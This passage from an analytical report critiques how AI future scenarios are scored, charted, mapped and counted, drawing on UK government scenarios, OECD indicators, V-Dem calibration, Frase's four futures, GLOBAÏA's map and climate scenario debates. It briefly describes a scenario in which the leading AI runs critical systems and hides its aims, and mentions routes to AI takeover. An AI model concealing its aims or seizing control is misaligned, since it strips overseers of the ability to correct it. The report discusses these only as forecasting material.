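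The annex that explains the changes omits four of them. Between AI Disrupts the Workforce and Transformation Economy, capability fell from 4 to 3 and security from 5 to 4. Between Knife's Edge and Take-Off, access rose from 1 to 2 and use fell from 5 to 4. Readers have to compare the full tables to trace a scenario from one set to the next.

### One number for several facts

The 2026 scenarios score capability only at levels 1, 3 and 5, and an annex describes all three. The other axes have descriptions only for their lowest and highest levels. Readers have to work out what a 4 means from the narratives, where the same number sometimes covers quite different conditions.

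Slow Burn and Transformation Economy both score 4 for security. In Slow Burn, AI systems still act unexpectedly and attackers can hijack them, but defences generally keep pace with attacks. In Transformation Economy, the systems generally do as intended, but serious misuse persists. The security axis combines whether AI obeys its operators with whether people misuse it, so two scenarios with different strengths get the same score. An official choosing between research on controlling AI and spending on cyber defence would need separate scores.

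The adoption score of 4, given to both Augmented Growth and Take-Off, has a similar problem. The axis combines how widely people use AI with how much autonomy they give it. People in Augmented Growth use AI widely but limit what it can do alone, whereas in Take-Off they let it run critical systems.

When an axis combines several questions, even the order of two scores can be doubtful. Take-Off has a 2 for distribution and Transformation Economy has a 1. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the most advanced systems, the public gets systems about six months behind them, and notable developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, but most people use their leading systems, and open-weight models continue to appear about 18 months behind. China's stronger position in Take-Off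 is a reason to give it the higher score, but a coder who cared more about public access could reverse the order.

### Averages that depend on the labels

Suppose two futures are scored on two axes, and higher is better on both. The first scores (4, 4) and the second (2, 5), so the first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. If the top level is numbered 10 instead of 5, the levels stay in the same order, so an ordinal scale loses nothing. But the second future's scores become (2, 10) and its average rises to 6, so it now ranks first even though neither future has changed.

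Averaging the scores assumes that the steps between levels are equal. The Office doesn't claim that they are, and it publishes no totals or averages. The 2026 scores for Transformation Economy and Take-Off each add up to 18. Changing the top level from 5 to 10 puts Take-Off ahead by 28 to 23, because it has two 5s and Transformation Economy has one. Counting each 4 as 4.5 instead puts Transformation Economy ahead by 19 to 18.5. Both changes keep the levels in the same order, so nothing in the scores favours any of these three results over the others.

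### Areas that depend on the order of the axes

The Office shows each scenario's scores on a radar chart, whose six axes run outwards from the centre at equal angles. A point on each axis marks the score, and lines join neighbouring points around a shaded area. This area measures nothing useful, although it is the most noticeable part of the chart.

Each pair of neighbouring lines forms a triangle with a 60-degree angle at the centre. If the scores on the two lines are *a* and *b*, its area is ½*ab* sin 60°, or about 0.433*ab*. The total area is therefore about 0.433 times the sum of the products of neighbouring scores, so a high score adds more area when the scores next to it are also high.

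Take two futures that each have three 5s and three 1s:

| Scores in order around the chart | Sum of neighbouring products | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 25 + 25 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 62 | 26.8 |
| 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 30 | 13.0 |

The first shape has more than twice the area of the second, although only the order of the scores differs. The areas also depend on the value at the centre. The Office's axes begin at 1, but its charts begin at 0. If the centre were 1, the first shape would have an area of 13.9 and the second would have none, because it would be just three spikes.

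The order of the axes also affects the real scenarios. In the published order, Transformation Economy covers 23.4 units and Take-Off 19.9. If the designer had swapped capability and security, Take-Off would cover 25.1 and Transformation Economy 21.7. The method doesn't determine which axis should come first.

The text descriptions of the charts, provided for people who cannot see them, give slightly different scores from the headings in the narrative. For Slow Burn, security is around 5 in the description and 4 in the heading. For Augmented Growth, cooperation is "around 4" in the description and 5 in the heading. The headings are the better source because each one is directly above the paragraph that explains it.

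### When a high score is bad

The text descriptions also present every high score as an achievement. Transformation Economy, in which many people have lost their jobs, is "led by Adoption, Security and Displacement". Augmented Growth, in which most people have kept their jobs, has "comparatively lower performance in Displacement".

Reversing the displacement scores, so that 5 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2, changes the totals considerably:

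| Scenario | Total of published scores | Total with displacement reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **Augmented Growth** | 22 | 24 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 18 | 16 |
| **Take-Off** | 18 | 14 |
| **Open Frontier** | 16 | 16 |
| **Slow Burn** | 13 | 17 |

Slow Burn rises from last place to second, and Take-Off falls from joint second place to last. These totals are no more meaningful than the earlier ones, but the change shows how much the ranking depends on a value judgement that the scores leave out.

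People disagree about which direction is better on other axes. Wide distribution in Open Frontier lowers prices and makes countries less dependent on the US, but it also gives criminals powerful tools. Higher capability brings medical discoveries but also, in Take-Off, a system that nobody can control.

Members of the public who discussed the 2023 scenarios preferred the one with the lowest total score. The Government Office for Science commissioned workshops with 32 people in three locations, each of whom took part twice. They liked AI Disappoints best, which totals 11, because it avoided the main risks of the other scenarios. Knife's Edge has the highest total, 17, and may have prompted the clearest expressions of fear. The organisers had told participants that the scenarios concentrated on risks, and 32 people cannot represent the country. Even so, the participants put safety above capability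 and did not rank the scenarios by adding up scores.

### The ranking that the scores do support

Dominance is one way to rank whole futures using ordinal scores. One future dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Relabelling the levels cannot change the result, because dominance uses only their order. Dominance requires deciding which direction is better on each axis, but not how much one axis matters compared with another.

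Dominance comparisons go wrong unless the reader knows whether a high score on each measure is good or bad. A reader who counts every high score as good will conclude that Augmented Growth dominates Slow Burn, because it ties on distribution and scores higher on everything else, including the number of workers that AI replaces.

Suppose instead that less displacement is better and that more is better on the other five axes. Augmented Growth then comes close to dominating all four of the others, but each time it is worse on one axis:

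| Compared with | Augmented Growth is worse on | Its score | The other scenario's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | Displacement | 2 | 1 |
| **Open Frontier** | Distribution | 3 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | Adoption | 4 | 5 |
| **Take-Off** | Capability | 3 | 5 |

No UK scenario dominates another under these directions. Someone who prefers Augmented Growth to Take-Off has to argue that its advantages in security, distribution, employment and cooperation matter more than Take-Off's faster scientific progress. Many people would agree, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

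Other directions give other results. Few people would object to more security, less displacement and more cooperation, although someone who dislikes paid work might want more displacement. The other three axes are more open to dispute, and they allow 2³ = 8 sets of directions:

| Capability: which is better? | Distribution: which is better? | Adoption: which is better? | Which scenario dominates which? |
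|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | More | None |
| More | More | Less | Augmented Growth dominates Transformation Economy |
| More | Less | More | Augmented Growth dominates Open Frontier |
| More | Less | Less | Slow Burn dominates Open Frontier |
| Less | More | More | Augmented Growth dominates Take-Off |
| Less | More | Less | Augmented Growth and Slow Burn each dominate Transformation Economy and Take-Off; Open Frontier dominates Take-Off |
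| Less | Less | More | Transformation Economy dominates Take-Off |
| Less | Less | Less | Slow Burn dominates Open Frontier |

No other scenario dominates Augmented Growth or Slow Burn in any row. Neither of these two dominates the other, because Augmented Growth has better security and Slow Burn has less displacement. Readers who agree on the three fixed directions can therefore use the scores to narrow the choice in seven of the eight cases, but they can never narrow it to one scenario using the scores alone.

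These results are only as reliable as the scores. If Slow Burn's distribution score were 2, as in the annex, the last row would change, because Slow Burn would dominate Take-Off as well as Open Frontier. If the disputed distribution scores of Transformation Economy and Take-Off were swapped, Transformation Economy would dominate Take-Off for people who want less capability, wider distribution and more adoption, but no longer for those who want narrower distribution.

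### A UK without a government policy

The Government Office for Science leaves new UK policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them. For example, an official could check whether a proposed retraining scheme would still work in the Transformation Economy scenario.

This design suits stress-testing, but the scenarios include little about who governs, because none of the six axes covers it. The distribution axis is mainly about who develops AI and who can use it, and the cooperation axis is about relations between countries. Readers do not learn whether a British court could overturn an AI system's decision, or whether people could refuse to deal with AI in a hospital or a benefits office.

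The narratives contain answers to some of the four governance questions for some scenarios. In Take-Off, people nominally approve the important decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations that they struggle to understand. The leading AI system controls critical systems and hides its aims, so people cannot see how much power it has. The entry for office-holders would still be "humans". Material provision is harder to code because only half of the displaced workers find new jobs in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off. How the other half live depends on government decisions on benefits and taxes, which the Office has left out.

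The rule has at least one apparent exception. In Augmented Growth, allies including the EU and the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have set shared international safety standards, so the UK has presumably helped to make them. An official who used this scenario to test joining an international safety agreement would be adding something it already contains. The exception also affects comparisons between scenarios, because Augmented Growth's 5 for cooperation depends partly on UK action, while the other scenarios assume that the UK takes no new action.

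### The OECD's written levels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published four scenarios in February 2026 for how AI might develop by 2030, as a baseline for studying AI's effects. The scenarios are ordered by technical progress, from stalling to accelerating, and not by how desirable they are.

The OECD provides written descriptions of its capability levels, following the approach of its 2025 AI Capability Indicators. The indicators compare AI with human abilities on nine scales, including language, social interaction, problem solving and the handling of physical objects. Each scale has five levels, and the highest corresponds to the full range of human ability in that area. A reader who disagrees with a rating can compare what AI systems do with the description of the level, but the UK set has no such description for a 4 in security.

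Separate scales can also show that an AI system is much better at language than at handling objects, a difference that a single capability score would lose. But written descriptions don't make the steps between levels equal, so averaging the levels from the nine scales would have the same fault as averaging the UK scores.

The trajectories include variations, which give readers some idea of how much a future can change under the same heading. In the UK set, each score is a single number, such as 3, even where the narrative would also fit a 2 or a 4.

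The OECD's four trajectories describe what AI can do and do not rank governance. A world with a given level of capability might be democratic or authoritarian, so anyone comparing the four on exit options or visible power would first have to describe how each world is governed. The OECD set is narrower than the UK set, but it avoids placing forms of government on a scale where "more" has no clear meaning.

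### Calibrating the people who give the scores

Some aspects of government do have an order, and political scientists have worked out how to rate them. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries' institutions year by year, usually with at least five experts for each question. One question asks how free citizens are to travel abroad and emigrate, which is close to the idea of an exit option. Its five levels, each with a written description, run from 0, where the authorities rarely let citizens leave, to 4, where they impose no restrictions.

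Experts may agree about a country but choose different levels because one of them is stricter. V-Dem handles this with a statistical model that Daniel Pemstein and colleagues developed. It treats the country's actual position as an unobserved number *z*, and it gives each expert personal thresholds between the levels. The probability that an expert chooses a particular level is

Φ(*upper* − β*z*) − Φ(*lower* − β*z*)

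where *lower* and *upper* are that expert's thresholds for the level, β measures how closely the expert's ratings follow *z*, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, two equally reliable experts (β = 1) might rate a country with *z* = 1.2. Expert A uses level 3 for values from 1.0 to 2.0, while Expert B, who is stricter, uses level 2 for values from 0.5 to 1.5. Expert A is most likely to choose level 3 (about 37 per cent) and Expert B level 2 (about 38 per cent). Their likely scores differ because they use the scale differently, but a simple average would treat this as a disagreement about the country.

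The model can only estimate the thresholds if different experts rate some of the same cases. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate more than one country. It also asks experts to rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented countries. If Expert B consistently rates the vignettes lower than Expert A does, the model can adjust for B's stricter standard. The resulting estimates have uncertainty ranges, which are wider where experts disagree or few have rated a country.

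The Office could borrow this method, since its scenarios are invented cases too. After workshops and peer review, it published one score for each of 30 cells without indicating how much people disagreed. It could ask several people to independently score every narrative, along with a few vignettes for each axis. For security, one vignette might describe a world where AI obeys its operators but criminals misuse it, and another a world where AI malfunctions but there is little misuse. If raters couldn't agree on which world is more secure, the Office would need to split the axis.

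Calibration makes raters' use of a scale comparable, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that experts' growing pessimism might explain part of the recent decline in democracy that expert ratings show, since more objective indicators had changed little. Researchers at V-Dem disputed this, partly because those indicators miss important kinds of decline. Both sides could look at election results and arrests of journalists, whereas people who rate a scenario have only its text.

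### What departments did with the scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which produced the 2023 scenarios, reports that officials have used them "widely across government" and that departments regularly ask for them. The 2026 report lists 13 government departments and bodies that took part in its scenario workshops, but taking part does not show that they used the scenarios to make decisions.

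The one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, whose officials supplied the case study. They assumed advanced AI would exist in every future because they wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern it. They therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each to more extreme conditions further in the future. They asked the same questions about all three, including what each would mean for patients, staff, social care and equity. They then refined the results with the help of interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

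The department also changed what the axes meant. It redefined access as the infrastructure and skills needed to deploy AI at scale, and security as whether rules could manage risks without making the UK less competitive. Those are sensible things for a health department to consider, but the published scores do not measure them. For example, the 2 for distribution in Take-Off reflects who controls the leading AI systems, not whether a hospital has enough computing power.

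Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier also had drawbacks. Open Frontier is the only scenario in which downloadable models are about as good as closed ones, and its narrative includes frequent cyberattacks by criminal groups. AI delivers least in Slow Burn, and the department did not use that scenario to examine what happens if a plan relies on savings that never arrive.

The case study shows that officials can adapt the scenarios and use them to structure interviews. The exercise was meant to find weak points in current strategies, but the case study doesn't name any strategy that failed a test or any policy that the department changed as a result.

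## Maps with two axes and lists of futures

The sociologist Peter Frase used two axes to describe four futures, compared with the six axes the Government Office for Science needed to describe five. Most readers can remember Frase's scheme after one look. He introduced it in a 2011 Jacobin essay, *Four Futures*, and expanded it into a 150-page book of the same name (Frase, 2016).

### Frase's four quadrants

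Frase assumes that machines will eventually do all the necessary work. In his account, the kind of society that follows depends on two questions. The material question is whether energy and raw materials are plentiful enough to give everyone a high standard of living. The political question is whether people share wealth as equals or an elite controls it.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
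| **Abundance** | **Communism**: people do whatever work they find fulfilling, and nobody needs a wage | **Rentism**: the owners of patents and copyrights charge for goods that machines could make almost for free |
| **Scarcity** | **Socialism**: everyone gets an allowance of energy and resources, and planners set the limits | **Exterminism**: the rich no longer need workers and may end up killing them |

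The square makes it easy to change one thing at a time. Communism and rentism have the same technology, which Frase illustrates with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a machine that makes any object on request. Under communism, anyone can ask it for a cup of tea, but under rentism they must first pay the company that owns the pattern for tea, and they struggle to earn the money because little paid work is left except for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards. This difference comes entirely from who owns the patterns. Moving from communism to socialism changes only how plentiful resources are, so people again need a state to decide how much each of them may consume.

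The equality axis combines two governance questions from earlier in the report, who governs and how people get what they need. At one end, people are free and equal and have an equal right to society's wealth. At the other, an elite dominates everyone else and controls their access to resources. Suppose an unelected planning office gives every person the same ration. The shares are equal, but an elite controls access to them, so this world fits half of each description. Frase wants planning to be democratic, and the Jacobin essay contrasts democratic planning with rule by bureaucrats, but the axis doesn't include that preference. He summarised the scheme in an interview, Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung's *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*, and defined the axis there by class and material equality, which would put the planning office clearly under socialism.

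Exterminism also covers several futures. Frase thinks the rich might first buy off the poor with welfare or retreat into guarded enclaves, but argues that neither arrangement would last. A reader who thinks the enclaves could last would still have to classify them as exterminism, even though the name means killing.

The book continues this future in a passage that Green (2018) quotes in *Book Review*, where the survivors dismantle their combat drones and settle into equality and abundance, "in other words, into communism". The world has then moved diagonally across the square, because far fewer people are sharing the same resources. The axes are therefore not independent, as the elite can end scarcity by killing. The final quadrant alone does not show whether communism grew out of shared automation or began with genocide.

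Frase calls the four futures ideal types and says both axes are scales with many points in between. The New Inquiry's *The End Is Always Near*, a review of the book, accepts that the square gains clarity by ignoring futures that depend on other questions. It also objects that Frase has to assume an equal society because he doesn't explain how one would come about.

The grid gives its four scenarios boxes of equal size, but readers did not give them equal attention. In *The Comforts of Dystopia*, Frase (2014) reports that readers of his essay remembered exterminism best and talked least about communism, which he considered the most hopeful and interesting of the four. This is his impression, and he gives no figures for it.

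### Counting dots on GLOBAÏA's map

For someone who shares Frase's politics, each of his axes has a good end, so communism is the best corner and exterminism the worst. The OECD (2024) built a similar matrix for AI governance, with safety and access as the axes, so it could label one corner ideal and the opposite corner the worst case before describing any scenario. Readers will probably look for a best and a worst corner in the next map too.

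GLOBAÏA, an organisation that makes data visualisations about threats to the planet, has published an interactive map of AI futures called *How It Could Go*. Each future is a dot, placed horizontally by how much control humans retain and vertically by how well they fare. The map has 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist, and users can add eight routes to an AI takeover. The summary counts all 34 as futures. GLOBAÏA concludes from the pattern that "most scenarios involve surrendering control."

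That may be true of the dots, but it does not show that people are likely to surrender control, because the number of dots depends on how finely the mapmaker divided the possibilities. In an invented example, humans keep control in three of five futures and surrender it in two. The mapmaker then splits one future into five variants, for example by giving an AI takeover five different causes.

| Version of the list | Keep control | Surrender control | Share of entries that surrender control | Probability of surrender if the original five are equally likely |
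|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five futures | 3 | 2 | 40% | 40% |
| One "surrender" future split into five | 3 | 6 | 67% | 40% |
| One "keep" future split into five | 7 | 2 | 22% | 40% |

The split gives the other side a majority of the entries, but that side's probability stays at 40 per cent because the five variants share the original future's 20 per cent. Splitting the future into three would also have produced a majority, with four entries out of seven.

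The eight takeover routes have this effect on GLOBAÏA's total. They all end with humans out of control but differ in how that happens. A majority of the map's 34 futures is 18, so with these eight included, only ten of the other 26 need to involve surrender for the statement to be true. A majority of the 26 alone would take 14. The text beside the map gives neither the count nor the point on the axis where control counts as surrendered.

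A defender of the statement could reply that the number of routes matters, because preventing an outcome means blocking every route to it. If eight independent routes each have a 2 per cent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the 2 per cent figure. If each route had a 0.1 per cent chance, the total would be about 0.8 per cent, and the map would look the same. The routes also have to be separate, because describing one route in two ways adds a dot to the map without making the outcome more likely.

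The count might instead be evidence of what experts write about. According to GLOBAÏA's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, the scenarios are the organisation's own synthesis of the expert literature. If GLOBAÏA listed the works it searched and gave a rule for when two stories count as one, the count would show which futures experts describe most often. But experts may well write more about losing control because they want to prevent it, so even a good count would measure how much attention they give a future, not how likely it is.

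GLOBAÏA adds that the downside scenarios are the ones that cannot be reversed. Neither axis shows whether a future can be reversed, so readers cannot check this claim from the scenarios' positions on the map. The claim also seems wrong for at least one pleasant future, Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator, in which most people are content but nobody could remove the AI if they changed their minds.

### What one dot conceals

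The description of the map does not explain how GLOBAÏA chose each position, and the *Observatory*'s methodology gives no rule for scoring the scenarios. A critic who thinks a dot belongs further left therefore has no stated reasoning to dispute. A position also implies more than a score from 1 to 5 does, because readers can see the gaps between dots. GLOBAÏA relies on those gaps when it says that the clustering reveals something. But if only the order of the ratings matters, as with the UK scores, a cluster may result from the numbers used to label that order. For example, control ratings of 1, 2, 8 and 9 form two clusters, which disappear if the same order is labeled 1, 2, 3 and 4.

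A future's vertical position has to represent everyone's wellbeing, which is a problem when groups fare very differently. In Exterminism, for example, suppose that wellbeing runs from 0 to 10 and can legitimately be averaged, and that 1 per cent of people live at 10 while the rest live at 2.

| Stage of exterminism | Average wellbeing of the living | Wellbeing of the worst-off survivor |
|---|---|---|
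| The rich live in guarded enclaves | 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.08 | 2 |
| The rich have killed everyone else | 10 | 10 |

If the vertical axis counts only survivors, mass murder moves the dot from near the bottom of the map to the very top. Scoring by the worst-off person doesn't fix this, because the dead are no longer counted. The mapmaker has to decide whether the axis covers everyone alive at the start or only those who remain, and readers cannot tell from a single dot which rule applies.

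The control axis has the same ambiguity as Tegmark's column on whether humans are in control, so exterminism belongs at the "control" end, next to any future in which everyone has a vote. Splitting each future into two dots, one for those who hold power and one for everybody else, would show the difference. It would also double the number of dots, so counting them would no longer give the number of futures.

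### A chart that keeps different questions apart

The p(doom) chart on the same GLOBAÏA page handles a similar problem much better. P(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that advanced AI turns out disastrously, but the numbers people give answer at least four different questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will kill or permanently subjugate everyone, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. The shape of each marker shows which question the person was answering.

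The *Observatory* cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 10 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a 2026 expert panel that gave 5 per cent for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. These are different outcomes, so the numbers alone don't show that the first group was twice as worried.

GLOBAÏA also removed every figure that it could not trace to the person's own words, so several prominent people have no marker. People who have spoken about the danger without giving a number appear in a separate band with their statements. GLOBAÏA does not guess a probability from the strength of their language, so their cells are "not stated" in the coding scheme used earlier in this report.

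It takes similar care when it compares these forecasts with safety limits for other technologies, many of which are yearly. If *P* is the chance of disaster by 2100 and *p* the yearly chance, assumed constant for 75 years, then

1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)⁷⁵

AI experts in a forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, which is about 1 in 2,500 a year. The limit for a single existing dam is 1 in 10,000 a year. GLOBAÏA does not convert the researchers' 10 per cent to a yearly risk because their survey set no date. The weakness of the yearly figure is that it assumes constant risk. If the whole 3 per cent fell within one decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 1 in 330.

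GLOBAÏA clearly knows that readers draw conclusions from layout. *Existential Risks* warns readers of its timeline of ideas about extinction that the panels' equal widths "say nothing at all about time". A similar note under the map, saying that the number of dots does not indicate the likelihood of losing control, would have prevented the mistake.

### A brainstorm with 73 entries

Unlike a map, a list needs no justification for where each scenario sits, but readers can still count its entries. *60+ Possible Futures* is a brainstorm that a user named Bart posted on the online forum LessWrong. He drew partly on Tegmark's scenarios and divided the list by whether anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can. By this report's count, it has 73 entries.

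| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| No AGI, because people prevent it | 10 |
| No AGI, because humanity goes extinct in another way | 3 |
| No AGI, because humanity takes a different path | 4 |
| No AGI, because of other factors | 5 |
| AGI, and humans die | 8 |
| AGI, humans survive, and things are somewhat normal | 23 |
| AGI, and humans survive but are very different | 11 |
| AGI, humans survive, and the universe "gets optimized" | 9 |

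Humans survive in 43 of the 51 futures with AGI, or 84 per cent. This does not contradict GLOBAÏA's statement, because humans can survive without keeping control. But someone who treated entries as evidence would find the map alarming and the list reassuring, and the reassurance would be no better justified than the alarm.

The sizes of the categories reflect how Bart divided up the scenarios and which ones commenters suggested. He made separate entries for a conscious AI that turns people into paperclips and a non-conscious AI that does the same. He listed one way of preventing AGI three times, with humans, cyborgs or a narrow AI taking the decisive step. The three entries he credits to commenters all went into the "somewhat normal" category, raising it from 20 to 23. In one of them, a small group of people uses AGI to rule the world, and some people would dispute that this is somewhat normal.

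Bart adds a suggested future if it doesn't substantially overlap with an existing one and he gives it at least a 0.01 per cent chance. If all 73 entries only just met that threshold, they would together account for only 0.73 per cent of the total probability. The rule keeps out the wildest ideas but is almost no guide to how likely the rest are, since one entry could be nearly 10,000 times as probable as another.

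Bart therefore asks readers how much probability they put on each future, which corrects the counting error. A reader might give 40 per cent to the eight futures in which AGI kills everyone and 23 per cent to the 23 "somewhat normal" ones. Entries would then average 5 per cent in the first category and 1 per cent in the second. If Bart later split an entry in two, a consistent reader would divide its probability between the halves, and the category's total would stay the same. A later section describes experiments that address whether real readers are this consistent.

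The probabilities in a list of futures need to add up to 100 per cent only if no two entries can both come true. One commenter called it close to 100 per cent certain that everyone will have a superintelligent personal assistant, and "borderline certain" that brain implants will raise human intelligence, that many people will live as uploads, and that humans and AIs will live side by side. If each of these is at least 90 per cent likely, the total is at least 360 per cent. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a world can have both personal assistants and brain implants. These entries would work better as separate yes-or-no columns than as alternatives in a single list. Another commenter made nearly the same point by suggesting that the real future would be a hybrid of several entries. Asking for probabilities was useful partly because it exposed this overlap, which a reader skimming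 the descriptions could easily miss.

### Who chooses the axes

Anyone who chooses rows and axes also decides which futures readers will not consider. Some recent papers make this criticism of AI futures in general, using Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future that institutions support and promote in public.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two 2024 essays about a future with AGI, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and the other by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett argues that such visions close off alternatives without refuting them. Futures in which AI develops at a different pace, or under different institutions, "simply do not appear". Sick and poor people in developing countries appear often in the essays as beneficiaries, but they had no part in writing them. Barkett's close reading supports claims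 about how the two essays are written, but he acknowledges that it cannot show whether they persuade readers.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups: people who warn that AI could cause human extinction, accelerationists who want to develop it faster, and critical scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They argue that each group's picture of the future narrows the policies it considers. Those who warn of extinction favour centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars regard reform as futile.

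The maps in this section are open to the same criticism. Frase writes as a socialist, and in all four of his quadrants humans own or share the machines, so there is no quadrant for a future governed by an AI. GLOBAÏA's map includes that future but doesn't address Frase's main question, because "human control" covers both democracy and rule by a billionaire with drones. GLOBAÏA also says that its outlook stresses the connections between human and non-human beings, but both of its axes are only about humans, so a future that is good for people and terrible for animals would sit near the top.

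However, a critic can find these omissions quickly because the axes are labelled. Barkett had to analyse the essays closely to show what they leave out, since prose has no empty column to reveal a missing question. GLOBAÏA defends some of its other charts on these grounds, calling them arguments "made precise enough to be argued with".

Oldenburg and Papyshev's own paper supports this reply. It is a small grid, with three groups as rows and four questions as columns, including whether the group thinks people can still change the course of AI. They publish the questions and name the one text that represents each group, so a reader can see that the text for the critical scholars, from the Distributed AI Research Institute, describes AI as something people can reshape or refuse. This fits badly with the suggestion that critical scholarship encourages fatalism, and the reader can ask whether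 a different text would have changed the row.

Noticing an omission doesn't correct it. Bart invited readers to name missing futures and added several, but he kept the final decision. When one commenter proposed that we live in a simulation whose laws prevent AGI, he replied that another entry already covered it. He asked another commenter to cut a philosophical scenario to about three sentences. Those commenters could argue with him because they were already on the forum. The people Barkett is concerned about, who appear in other people's futures without helping to write them, would first have to learn that the list exists.

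## Climate scenarios and the dispute over leaving out probabilities

Bart asked readers to put their own probability on each future in his list. Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether the people who write scenarios should assign the probabilities themselves. The Centre for Future Generations names climate scenarios as a model for its own. Researchers have used climate scenarios since 1990, long enough to show how readers treat futures presented together without likelihoods. One scenario with very high emissions was designed as the top of a range but became widely known as "business as usual".

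### Forty scenarios, all "equally sound"

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. Six modelling teams produced them from four stories about the twenty-first century.

| Family | Story |
|---|---|
| **A1** | Economies grow very fast and income gaps between regions shrink; three groups within the family differ in energy technology |
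| **A2** | Regions rely on themselves, population keeps rising, and growth is slower and more fragmented |
| **B1** | The world moves to a service and information economy and looks for global solutions to environmental problems |
| **B2** | People look for local solutions, and economic growth is moderate |

The IPCC called all the scenarios "equally sound" in *Box SPM-1*, its summary of the scenario families, and assigned them no probabilities. Four scenarios served as "markers" to illustrate the families, but they were not meant to be more likely than the rest. *Emissions Scenarios* excludes only outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios. The instructions for the report also ruled out new climate policies, so every scenario assumes that governments adopt none.

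"Equally sound" may mean equally well constructed rather than equally likely. A reader who needs a probability could easily take it to mean equally likely, and would then have to decide what to count, such as scenarios or groups. The A1 family contains 17 of the 40 scenarios and three of the six groups. Its fossil-intensive group contains six scenarios.

| What gets equal weight | Probability of A1 | Probability of fossil-intensive A1 |
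|---|---|---|
| The four families | 25% | 8% |
| The six groups | 50% | 17% |
| The 40 scenarios | 42.5% | 15% |

The fossil-intensive future is twice as likely in the second row as in the first, and the IPCC's wording gives no reason to prefer one row over the other. Counting dots on GLOBAÏA's map has the same problem.

### The exchange of 2001

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to leaving out probabilities in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature* in May 2001. He argued that people deciding how to respond to warming first need to know how likely it is. If experts decline to estimate this, users will supply their own probabilities, even though they usually know less than the experts about the assumptions behind each scenario.

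An invented example shows how hard it is to avoid a judgement about likelihood. A coastal town can build a low sea wall for 10 million dollars or a high one for 30 million. If the sea rises a lot, the low wall will fail and floods will cost 200 million. The high wall is worth the extra 20 million, on average, if the probability of a large rise is more than 20/200, or 10 per cent. To get the lowest expected cost, the town doesn't need an exact probability, but it does have to judge whether the probability is above or below 10 per cent.

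Some decision rules need no probabilities. For example, the town could choose the wall with the smaller worst regret, meaning the most it might lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. The low wall's worst regret is 180 million (10 + 200 − 30) and the high wall's is 20 million, so the town would build the high wall. It would do so even if the chance of a large rise were one in a million. This choice depends on whether the list of scenarios includes a large rise, so whoever writes the list has made the judgement about likelihood for the town.

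Smith and Stern (2011) take a middle position. They accept that nobody can do an expected-utility analysis, which weights each outcome by its probability, without usable probabilities. But they argue that governments can still act rationally by managing risks, as people do when they insure a house without knowing the chance of a fire. This argument answers anyone who uses missing probabilities as an excuse for delay, but it doesn't fully answer Schneider, because even a cautious government has to choose which dangers to spend money on.

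Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied to Schneider in July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. In the natural sciences, they argued, probabilities come from repeated experiments, but this century will happen only once. Emissions also depend on choices that people have not yet made, and expert probabilities for such choices could give a false impression of knowledge.

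The lack of repetition is the weaker part of their reply. A probability can express how strongly someone expects a single event, and forecasters who do this for many different events can check whether the things they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. But nobody can build up a record of hundred-year forecasts, so expert probabilities for something as distant as emissions in 2100 deserve less trust than those for next year's election.

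Their argument about choice is stronger. A government deciding whether to tax carbon gains little from hearing that it has a 40 per cent chance of doing so. If it treats that number as a fact, it may even stop deliberating. But it can use a conditional probability, such as the chance that emissions fall by half if it introduces the tax. The IPCC scenarios were already conditional, since they assumed no new climate policy. The IPCC could have estimated how likely each scenario was on that assumption without predicting governments' climate decisions.

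### Five pathways and their governments

Researchers later replaced the four families with five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). They arranged the pathways on two axes that mattered to their users: how hard it would be to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changing climate (adaptation). The axes form a square with one pathway at each corner and the fifth in the middle. Brian O'Neill and colleagues published the narratives in 2017 with a table that also describes institutions, so the SSPs are a scenario grid with a column on government.

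| Pathway | Mitigation | Adaptation | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SSP1: Sustainability** | Easier | Easier | Effective nationally and internationally |
| **SSP2: Middle of the road** | Moderate | Moderate | Uneven |
| **SSP3: Regional rivalry** | Harder | Harder | Weak global institutions, with national governments in charge |
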